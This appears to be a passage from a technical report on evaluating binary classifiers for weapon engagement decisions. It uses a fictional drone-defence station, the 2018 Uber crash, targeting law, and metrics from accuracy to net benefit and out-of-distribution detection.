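*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites two estimates of r, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, for auditors. An auditor's miss is passing a company that is about to fail, and a false alarm is condemning a sound one. One estimate put r at about 35. The other put it between 10 and 50, which corresponds to a threshold between 9% and 2%.

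If people can't give a number for r, the paper's fallback is to have them rank possible results. Suppose a commander prefers the station's actual year, with 144 false engagements and 16 misses, to a year with 99 and 24. Then r must be above 5.6 for her. Suppose she also prefers it to a year at the lower threshold described earlier, with 744 false engagements and 10 misses. Then r must be below 100. These two preferences narrow the range enough to rule out some policies, even though she never gave a value for r.

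### The Uber test car

Engineers can also settle the trade-off without stating how bad each error would be. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

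The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design made no allowance for. Even when the software recognised a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, it didn't assume that the person was trying to cross, though it might infer that from steady movement.

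Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake for the next second, while the car travelled roughly 19 metres. Uber told investigators that it had built in this delay, known as action suppression, because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not warn her that the delay had begun. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car was doing 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

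Braking for nothing is a wrongful engagement, and failing to brake for a person is a missed threat. The delay reduced wrongful engagements but increased missed threats. That might be a reasonable trade if an alert human catches the misses, since each one then does little harm, and Uber was relying on its operators to do that. But a miss was much more dangerous than the design assumed, because this operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB gave her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators had contributed.

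A shorter delay would have changed the car's settings, but it wouldn't have helped the software recognise a person crossing mid-block, which needed a better detector. Uber later worked on both problems, changing the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash.

### Capping false engagements instead

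An owner who can't or won't say how much worse one error is than the other can set the highest tolerable false-engagement rate and catch as many threats as possible within it. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Swets and colleagues describe the same goal and say it may suit cases where people can agree that a false-positive rate of, say, 10% is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. If the system produces a single score, the owner lowers the threshold until the false-engagement rate reaches that limit.

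At the power station, capping false engagements at 1% of novel benign tracks would cut them from 45 to 9 a year, but would also cut detection of novel threats from 40% to 18%. The cap has to apply to novel tracks separately, because the present system would pass an overall cap of 0.2% (its pooled rate is 0.14%) while still firing on one novel benign track in 20.

The main attraction of a cap, and also its main weakness, is that it doesn't require a base rate, which nobody has for a threat they've never met. Suppose the enemy sends the 900 extra novel drones imagined earlier. The 1% cap would let through about 207 more of them than the current setting does to spare 36 harmless tracks, a trade few commanders would defend. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how far values should affect the standard of evidence in science, argue that nobody can sensibly set a threshold without base-rate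 information.

Minimising the total harm from both kinds of error makes most sense when one organisation bears all of it and has good records of how often each kind of case turns up, as with a bank's fraud filter. A cap on wrongful engagements makes more sense when the victims are outsiders who get nothing in return, such as passengers on an airliner, or when the base rate is a guess. For novel threats a cap is probably the better starting point, as long as the owner works out how many more threats the system would miss in a surge because of it and decides beforehand who may lift it.

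### Law as a limit on the price

Giving a missed threat much more weight than a wrongful engagement lets a system attack things that are probably harmless. At r = 10, the threshold for engaging is a 9% probability of a threat, so ten out of 11 tracks that only just qualify are benign. That may be acceptable for a filter that blocks bank cards, but many people think it is indefensible when the benign cases are human beings.

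Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for places normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools, when it is doubtful whether they are contributing to military action.

The United States never ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to reject the presumption. *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, a post on the West Point blog Articles of War, quotes one of the manual's reasons, which was that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. This objection is serious because if an enemy disguises attack drones as crop-sprayers to avoid being fired on, the two sets of scores move closer together and every threshold performs worse.

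The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. According to Articles of War, the revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time "indicates" a military objective. As far as is publicly known, that wording still stands. The manual represents the Defense Department's view, not necessarily that of the whole government. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) thought the update significantly changed the department's reading of the law but left confusion about how to implement it.

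The Pentagon also revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The Pentagon hasn't released the doctrine, so outsiders can't check how the text treats doubtful targets.

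Neither the protocol nor the manual's presumption specifies a probability. But if information "indicates" a military objective only when it makes one more likely than not, the law would bar an attacker from setting the threshold below 50%, however terrible a miss would be. At the power station in wartime, neither a familiar alarm, at 43%, nor a novel one, at 15%, would be enough by itself to justify firing.

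The legal duty also covers how the attacker arrived at the probability. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, stress Article 57 of the protocol, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. They discuss the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people. Press reports suggest that AI systems helped with the operation and that analysts had warned years earlier that the targeting database was out of date. If that is right, a high score for the school would have been no defence, because the attackers should have known not to trust the data used to produce it. Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that fast, AI-assisted targeting will gradually change what counts as a reasonable check, weakening the duty without any change to the text of the law.

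People who favour explicit costs reply that every threshold implies a cost ratio of (1 − threshold) ÷ threshold, whether or not anyone admits it. A radiologist who follows up at a 5% chance of cancer is acting as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 2%, 49 times as bad. A legal minimum of 50% implies a ratio of 1. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision-makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal their ratio, or don't know that they have one, which is a problem, as the power station's accidental 40 and 12 show.

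A constraint on wrongful engagements does imply a ratio between the weights of the two errors, but that doesn't prove the constraint is only a weighting. If the enemy fits a deadlier warhead, somebody minimising expected harm will lower the threshold for engaging, while somebody obeying a constraint will leave it where it is. The ratio implied today doesn't show which of them is right.

Making the weights explicit does not guarantee that they are sensible. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose that software should weight ethical measures automatically when it tests military plans in simulation. A commander would approve the measures beforehand and choose among the final plans. The weights would depend on how much each measure varies, so casualties that stay high in every scenario would get less weight. Such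 weights may help distinguish between plans, but they do not measure how bad a death is, and the paper concedes that its definition of importance differs from subjective importance.

A single system can combine the two views. Lawyers and commanders would set a minimum probability below which it may never engage, and the relative weights of the two errors would set the threshold only above that minimum. If the minimum is 50%, the weights can raise the threshold above 50% but can't lower it further. An owner who thinks a false engagement is four times as bad as a miss would raise the threshold to 80%. An owner who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false engagement would have to stay at 50% and look for a better detector.

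## Can one number sum up both errors?

In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried to forecast tornadoes. Usually twice a day, he predicted whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured one. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results:

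| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That rule would have missed all 51 occasions when there was a tornado, 28 of which Finley forecast correctly.

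Finley's score was accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. Out of 100,000 tracks, the fictional power station's system correctly engages 84 threats and holds on 99,756 benign tracks, so its accuracy is 99.84%. A system that never engages anything scores 99.90%. Accuracy weights a missed threat and a wrongful engagement equally, which amounts to a cost ratio r of 1.

Accuracy is still a popular measure for binary classifiers. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. It found that accuracy was the most common measure for these classifiers at two of the three, appearing in more than half the papers.

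### Four scores and two systems

Suppose a rival firm offers the power station a more cautious system. On the same year's tracks, it would have engaged 60 threats instead of 84, but only 20 benign tracks instead of 144. The table compares the two systems on accuracy and three popular alternatives.

| Score | Present system | Cautious rival | False engagements that weigh as much as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
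| Accuracy | 99.84% | 99.94% | 1 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.7 to 4.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.9% | 80.0% | 999 |

The rival does better on the first three scores and worse on the fourth because the scores weigh missed threats against false engagements differently. Nobody at the power station chose any of these weightings. The last column gives each one as the number of extra false engagements that would cancel out the benefit of stopping one more threat.

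If a miss is r times as bad as a false engagement, the present system has a weighted error total of 144 + 16r and the rival has 20 + 40r, so the present system is better only if r is above about 5.2. A commander who thinks a miss is ten times as bad would therefore pick the wrong system by using F1, and one who thinks it is three times as bad would do so by using balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases on which the system holds:

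balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-engagement rate) / 2

Each of the station's 100 threats counts for 1/100 of the first rate, and each of its 99,900 benign tracks counts for 1/99,900 of the second, so one miss lowers the score as much as 999 false engagements. In reply to Finley, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a version of this score, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gave Finley 0.523. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page of worked examples from an Australian weather-research body, notes that Peirce's measure tends towards the detection rate when the event is rare. If a lower threshold at the power station stopped six more threats but caused 600 more false engagements, balanced accuracy would rise from 91.9% to 94.6%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a contest for software that looks for early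 cancer in the gullet, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a detector's usefulness for this reason.

F1 leaves out the benign cases on which the system correctly held:

F1 = 2 × threats engaged / (2 × threats engaged + false engagements + misses)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. Gilbert proposed a similar measure in 1884, dividing Finley's 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which a tornado occurred or was forecast. The two measures always rank systems in the same order. The weight F1 gives to a missed threat, relative to a false engagement, falls as the score rises. Stopping one extra threat offsets 2.9 false engagements for the present system but only 2.0 for the rival. It's hard to see why a missed drone should matter less when the system is better. F1 also depends on which class the testers are trying to detect. If they choose benign tracks instead of threats,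 the present system's F1 rises from 0.51 to 0.999.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary statistical correlation between what the system did and what it should have done. With TP for threats engaged, TN for benign cases held, FP for false engagements and FN for misses, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and random decisions score about 0 at any base rate. This is an advantage over F1, whose value for random decisions changes with the share of threats, as Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) found by simulation in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*. But they also warn that the Matthews correlation can become unstable when one class is extremely rare. Its formula uses all four counts, but when threats are very rare, correct holds barely affect the result, which is almost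 equal to the square root of precision times the detection rate. At the station that is √(0.37 × 0.84), or 0.56.

M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, proposed the square of this correlation in 1885. He later tried correcting Finley's accuracy for lucky guesses, which lowered it to 0.355, but he disowned the result, writing that correcting such percentages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

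These scores can also fall when a system improves. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested 32 measures on a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's probabilities were too low, so they recalibrated it. Measures that reward correct probabilities improved, but accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation all got worse. The decision threshold was 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating too aggressively on a benign tumour, but none of those three scores uses that ratio.

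### The argument over curves

All four scores depend on the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve doesn't. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If the station's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the area is above 0.999 for familiar tracks, 0.84 for novel ones, and 0.995 for all tracks together. The pooled figure is high because 99% of the benign tracks are familiar, and even novel threats score higher than most of those. A seller could truthfully advertise 0.995 for a system that misses 60% of novel threats at its current setting and is wrong in most of its engagements.

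The main alternative is to plot precision against the detection rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall. The area under this precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision across all detection rates. Random scores give an area equal to the base rate, so the area means little unless the base rate is also reported. The area is about 0.17 on the station's novel tracks. With 200 novel threats a year instead of 20, the same software would score about 0.58, while its ROC area would stay at 0.84.

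Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead when threats are rare, because readers see a tiny false-positive rate, such as the station's 0.14%, and don't realise how many false alarms it means. Many researchers later repeated a stronger claim, that the area under the precision-recall curve is simply the better score for rare events.

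McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the stronger claim. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of those, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Their mathematical argument starts by setting the threshold at each threat's score in turn and finding the false-positive rate there.

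1. The ROC area is 1 minus the plain average of those false-positive rates.
2. For the precision-recall area, each false-positive rate is first divided by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. The area is 1 minus the average of the results, multiplied by the share of cases that are benign.
3. Few cases score above a high threshold, so dividing by that share makes errors near the top of the ranking count for more.

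Suppose a benign track scores just above a threat, and an engineer fixes the software so that the two swap places. The ROC area rises by the same amount wherever the pair was in the ranking, but the precision-recall area rises more if the pair was near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the threats are. They recommend the ROC area when misses are especially harmful, as in cancer screening, and the precision-recall area when false positives do much more harm than misses.

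This matters for unfamiliar threats, which tend to get lower scores than familiar ones. A developer who compares software versions by precision-recall area will give less credit to a version that raises novel drones from the bottom of the ranking than to one that corrects errors at the top. The measure can also favour groups in which threats are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%. Improving the precision-recall area mostly helped the first group, and in one set-up it made the ranking worse in the second. Their results on real data were weaker and mixed.

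Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reached a similar view by simulating three classifiers on sets of 10,000 cases. As they reduced the share of positives from half to 1%, the ROC areas stayed the same, but the precision-recall areas changed drastically. Subtracting a random classifier's score from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, didn't remove the effect. The researchers suggest measuring only the left-hand part of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is low, and use a limit of 10%. At the power station, that limit would allow false positives on 9,990 benign tracks a year, so a useful limit would need to be far lower, perhaps 0.2%.

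Researchers still disagree about which summary score to use. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on software that looks for a rare heart condition, still uses average precision as its main score because it is sensitive to the top of the ranked list, where a screening tool operates. It also reports the ROC area and acknowledges that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different base rates. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures when the share of detections that are false has to stay under control. It instead measures the highest detection rate possible at each limit on that share. *AUC is not the problem*, a rebuttal to another attack on the ROC area, argues that many of the faults critics find would apply to any metric used alone.

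Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve seems a good basis for approving a system that can fire. The ROC area can show whether the software ranks novel threats above novel benign cases at all, but nearly all of the curve describes settings that no commander would use. The precision-recall area reflects how many alarms would be false, but only if the base rate is known, and nobody knows the base rate of a novel threat.

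### Fixing detection at 95%

Researchers who test classifiers on unfamiliar inputs often report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. They lower the threshold until the system catches 95% of threats, then measure the share of benign cases that score above it. For the station, this rate is 0.1% on familiar tracks and 60% on novel ones. With all tracks pooled, it is about 2%. At that pooled threshold, the system would make nearly 2,000 false engagements and still miss almost a quarter of novel threats.

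Van Calster and colleagues argue that requiring a minimum detection rate has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to meet it depends on the software and the base rate rather than on how bad each kind of error is. Catching 95% of the station's novel threats would stop 11 more drones a year and hit 495 more benign tracks. That is worth doing only if a miss is more than 45 times as bad as a false engagement.

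In practice, the owner also can't find the threshold that catches 95% of novel threats without first collecting examples of them. When novel threats first arrive, the system will still be using a threshold set using familiar cases.

### Hand's objection and net benefit

The statistician David Hand made a deeper criticism of the ROC area in 2009. For a calibrated system, the area is equivalent to an average cost of errors over many cost ratios, and the system's own scores determine how much each ratio counts. As *A Consequentialist Critique* explains, this means that the software's scores in effect determine how bad a missed cancer is considered to be. Two systems whose scores are spread differently are therefore judged by different standards.

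Those standards can be odd. At the station, only 0.1% of tracks are threats, so a calibrated system's scores must average 0.1%, and no more than a tenth of the tracks can score above 1%. At least 90% of the cost ratios in the average therefore make a miss at least 99 times as bad as a false engagement. Van Calster and colleagues reasonably defend the ROC area as a measure of ranking that was never meant to include costs, but they agree that no value of it shows that a model is useful.

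They recommend net benefit for that purpose. In this report's terms, it is

net benefit = (threats engaged − false engagements ÷ r) / all cases

The result is easier to read without the final division, because it is then a number of threats stopped after a deduction for harm done. For the year at the power station it comes to:

| Cost ratio r | Present system | Cautious rival | Hold on everything |
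|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 36 | 53 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 58 | 0 |
| 30 | 79 | 59 | 0 |

A graph of these figures is called a decision curve. It lets people compare systems without first agreeing on r. For the ovarian-tumour model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. At every threshold in that range, the model beat operating aggressively on everyone or on no one, so the disagreement didn't affect whether to use it. At the power station, people who put r between 6 and 30 can agree on the present system, but if some put it at 3 and others at 10, they need to argue about the costs.

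Cost curves are similar. They plot the expected cost of errors over a range of cost ratios, and they can also vary the base rate. The usual method picks the threshold with the lowest expected cost for each ratio, which can overstate the performance of a system whose owner won't be able to adjust the threshold that precisely. With net benefit, the costs determine the threshold, so poor calibration lowers the score. If a weapon will go into service with one fixed threshold, the testers should use that threshold in either graph.

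An owner who insists on a single number can average the costs over a range of cost ratios. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for a threat, 0 for a benign case). It amounts to such an average over every possible cost ratio, including implausible ones. *A Consequentialist Critique* offers a version limited to a range the owner considers plausible.

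Most of this thinking dates from the time of Finley's forecasts. According to Murphy, Peirce's short 1884 paper included a formula for the average profit per forecast. In 1890 another critic, Nichols, added that this profit should be compared with what people would have gained by relying on their own experience and weather signs.

### Engagements that come too late

Uber's test car in Tempe detected an emergency just over a second before it hit a woman. A score based only on whether the software recognised the danger would treat this as a success.

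Most scores ignore how early the alarm is raised. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025), in *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, point out that accuracy and F1 count correctly labelled data points, and one attack may produce hundreds of them. Suppose a drone's approach gives 100 radar readings. Software that flags only the last 60 gets 60%, while software that flags only the first ten gets 10%, even though the second gives the defenders far more time. Many network datasets make the problem worse because they summarise a whole connection as a single record. A detector trained on those has to wait until the connection ends, by which time the intruder may have finished.

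Puccetti and Ceccarelli measure attack latency, the gap between the first data point of an attack and the first one that the detector correctly flags. They set several limits on the false-positive rate and measure the latency at each. An owner can then see how much warning time they would lose by setting a stricter limit. They tried the method on a railway system, an industrial monitoring device and a network of sensors, and found that latency showed differences between detectors that the usual metrics did not show.

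Latency has to be compared with a deadline to show whether a detection was useful. Suppose an interceptor at the power station needs 40 seconds to reach a drone, and the system gives it less than that for 14 (ten familiar and four novel) of the 84 threats it engages. For the people on the ground, those 14 are effectively misses. Counting them as misses lowers the detection rate from 84% to 70% overall, and from 40% to 20% for novel threats. If the cautious rival always engages in time, the cost ratio at which the present system becomes the better choice rises from 5.2 to 12.4.

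An average delay can hide missed threats because it leaves out any threat the system never detects. A detector that catches only the easiest attacks may therefore look very quick. Measuring the share of all threats engaged before the deadline avoids this problem.

A designer can often reduce both errors by delaying the decision, because waiting usually gives the software more evidence. But each new reading is another chance for a benign track to cross the threshold. If the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per reading becomes about 1% per track over 100 readings. So testers have to count both errors per track, over the whole time the system watches it.

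### What a test report should state

The totals for the two systems don't separate familiar threats from novel ones. A buyer needs that breakdown and can't recover it from any score computed from the totals. The rival's 60 threats might all be familiar drones. If they are, and the enemy sends 900 extra novel ones, the present system would stop 360 of them and the rival none. The present system would then have the lower total cost at any cost ratio above about 0.3, instead of only above 5.2.

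A usable report would give at least the following, with the power station's figures as an example:

- The detection rate and false-engagement rate, separately for familiar and novel cases, with raw counts and uncertainty intervals. The counts are 76 of 80 and 99 of 99,000 for familiar tracks, and 8 of 20 and 45 of 900 for novel ones.
- The threshold behind all four rates, and whether the testers fixed it before they saw the novel cases.
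- The base rates assumed for use in the field. For familiar tracks the station might assume 0.08%, and for novel ones a range from 0.2% to 18%.
- The range of cost ratios over which the system beats holding on everything. It starts at 1.3 for familiar alarms and 5.6 for novel ones.
- The deadline for a useful engagement, and the share of familiar and novel threats engaged before it.

*Definitions and Performance Measures* adds that every result applies to particular operating conditions, such as the sensor's mode, the background and the weather, and that even "day" and "night" need definitions. If the software gives probabilities, the report should also include a graph showing how often cases at each predicted probability turned out to be threats. Van Calster and colleagues consider this kind of graph essential in medicine.

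A buyer comparing ten bids will still want one number to rank them by. That number can be net benefit at an agreed cost ratio and base rate, calculated separately for novel cases and with late engagements counted as misses.

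## What counts as an unseen case, and how is a test of such cases built?

Separate error rates for novel cases are only useful if the testers have a sensible rule for deciding which cases are novel. A case can be new in at least four ways, and each can happen to harmless objects as well as hostile ones. These are examples for the fictional power station:

| What is new | Threat | Benign case |
|---|---|---|
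| The conditions | A common attack drone in heavy snow | An airliner that a storm has forced low over the site |
| The kind of object | An attack drone with a new airframe | A new make of crop-sprayer |
| The meaning of a familiar object | An ordinary crop-sprayer that the enemy has begun to load with explosives | A model of attack drone that friendly forces have begun to fly |
| The disguise | An attack drone built to look like a delivery drone | An unarmed decoy built to look like an attack drone |

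*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases in development and those in use. Here x is what the sensors record and y is the true label, threat or benign.

- Covariate shift: the mix of readings, p(x), changes, but the meaning of any given reading, p(y|x), does not. An example is a camera system trained by day and used at night.
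- Label shift: the share of each label, p(y), changes, but each label still produces the same readings, p(x|y). At the power station this is a change in the base rate, which Bayes' rule can correct.
- Concept shift: the readings stay the same, but their meaning, p(y|x), changes.

New conditions are a covariate shift, and they can come from the machine itself as well as from the weather. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that start to blur and a software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

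A concept shift occurs when a familiar object takes on a new meaning. If the enemy loads explosives into an ordinary crop-sprayer, its radar return may look the same as before. In that case, better software cannot identify the threat from the radar return alone, and somebody has to supply outside information, such as a flight plan or an intelligence warning. A fair test gives the system whatever information of this kind it would have in use.

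These definitions don't fit a new kind of object as well. Researchers who work on image classifiers usually treat it as a new label, so the classifier can't be right because the correct answer isn't one of its options. But the station's software chooses only between threat and benign, so it can be right about an airframe it has no category for, as it is for eight of the 20 novel threats.

Disguise is different because an opponent chooses it. The error rate on disguised threats depends on how much the opponent knows about the system and how long they have had to experiment, so a test result means little unless the testers report both.

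A test needs novel benign cases as much as novel threats. A system that engages everything unfamiliar would score 100% on a test made up only of novel threats. The DARPA evaluation of intrusion detectors may have had a similar gap.

### Open-set recognition

An ordinary classifier has to put every input into one of the classes it was built with. The survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains that it divides the whole space of possible inputs among those classes. If the power station's software had classes only for airliners, birds and attack drones, it would have to label a weather balloon as one of the three.

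Open-set recognition is the task of sorting known classes correctly while also recognising when something belongs to none of them. Walter Scheirer and colleagues were the first to formalise it, in 2013, according to *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018). The central idea is "open space", the part of the input space that is far from any training example. Giving an object there a known label is a gamble, and *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) measures the gamble like this:

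open space risk = volume of open space given a known label ÷ total volume given that label

A classifier that calls everything fast and small an attack drone has a high open space risk. Accepting only close matches to known drones keeps this risk low, but the classifier may then reject a known drone seen from an odd angle. Open-set methods therefore try to balance open space risk against errors on the training data. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) points out that open space risk is hard to analyse numerically because the unknown classes are absent from training.

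The same survey describes a measure called openness, which is zero when a test contains only classes from training and rises as the testers add others. It counts classes but doesn't measure how hard they are. Adding ten kinds of kite to the power station's test would increase openness as much as ten new kinds of attack drone.

Testers also need to know which unknowns the developers already used in training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes "known unknown" classes, such as background images that developers include in training as examples of none of the known classes, from "unknown unknown" classes, which are missing from training. Only unknown unknowns are novel, so if the station's developers trained the software to reject weather balloons, a test with more weather balloons measures performance on familiar cases.

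### Unfamiliar does not mean hostile

Researchers also divide new kinds of object into near novelty, which resembles the training data, and far novelty, which doesn't. Near novelty is usually harder to notice, but the difficulty of a threat decision depends on which familiar objects the new one resembles. A new attack drone that looks like an old attack drone is easy to classify correctly, even if the software doesn't detect that it is new. A new attack drone that looks like a crop-sprayer is hard, and so is a new crop-sprayer that looks like an attack drone. A seller can make a test of "unseen threats" easy by filling it with slight variations on old ones.

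Detecting unfamiliar objects is also different from detecting hostile ones. The power station sees 920 novel tracks a year, of which 20 are threats. If it had a perfect novelty detector and engaged everything the detector flagged, it would hit 900 harmless objects to stop 20 threats, and all 80 familiar threats would get through. A novelty flag is therefore not a reason to fire, though it can be a reason to call a person or to distrust a score.

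Existing novelty detectors also have significant limitations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise a common approach to out-of-distribution detection, which uses the internal signals of a classifier trained on familiar classes to spot unfamiliar inputs. The approach has two main versions. One measures how far an input's features (the numbers the classifier uses to represent it) lie from those of the training data. The other measures how unsure the classifier is about which familiar label to choose. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

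The distance method fails when the classifier hasn't learned the features that distinguish an unseen case from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network that told aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an ROC area of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

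The uncertainty method fails because a classifier can give a wrong label with high confidence. Across 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The method can also mistake a familiar photograph for an unfamiliar one, because a photograph showing several objects can make the label uncertain.

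The popular remedies also have problems. One is to add an "unseen" class and train it on examples of other things. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy trains the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of outliers. This improved detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in new conditions by more than 10%. A single rate for "novel cases" could hide this trade-off, so the four rows of the table above need separate results.

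Larger models help, but slowly. To get a rough estimate of the best any distance method could do, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Even with the features of their largest model, its ROC area was below 0.95 on a hard test. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong, because a more complex classifier might find differences that a linear one can't. Still, the paper is convincing in its main argument that a classifier isn't trained to learn what separates its classes from things outside its training data.

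Hodge and colleagues are more hopeful about novelty detection and consider it crucial to making autonomous systems safe. But they want developers to state a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". These rates matter a great deal when novelty is rare. Suppose the station's novelty detector accepted 95% of familiar tracks and 60% of novel ones as familiar, as in Li and colleagues' image tests. In a year it would let about 550 novel tracks pass as familiar. It would flag the other 370 as novel, along with nearly 5,000 familiar ones, so only 7% of the flagged tracks would be novel. The real figures for radar tracks could be better or worse than those for images. But the policy of engaging familiar alarms and holding on novel ones, which looked best at some cost ratios, depends on these figures.

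Testers should therefore use records of what went into development, rather than the system's own novelty detector, to decide which test cases count as novel.

### Building the test set

At the power station, the natural unit for the test is one track, followed until it is too late to intercept. The testers then list the conditions in which the owner expects the system to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may not hold outside it. Limiting guarantees in this way is reasonable for a car sold only in Europe, which doesn't need to recognize Chinese road signs, but the seller of a weapon could use the limit as a loophole by declaring every surprise outside the domain. An enemy also has no reason to stay inside it.

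No list of conditions will be complete. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, background objects, friendly forces and enemy actions can easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from a research institute that advises the Pentagon, argues that random sampling won't solve this problem, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur, even without an enemy. Because testers can't draw a representative sample of future surprises, a test can only measure performance on particular kinds of novelty, which the testers should name.

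To test a system on novel cases, developers have to keep whole groups of recordings out of training, tuning and threshold-setting. Holding out a type of drone tests new kinds of object, holding out a site or a season tests new conditions, and holding out the most recent months can catch changes of meaning. The usual method is to shuffle all the recordings and set aside a random fifth, but then every kind of object in the test probably appears in training too.

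Holding some drones out of training might make the system perform worse. Its makers can train it on those drones after the test, but the measured rates then apply to the old version, and the new one needs a new held-out set.

Each threat in the test should have a benign near-twin, a harmless case that resembles it in every respect except what makes it hostile. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle whose software appears to recognise stop signs but is really reacting to a shade of red. A test with many stop signs and no other red objects would never reveal this.

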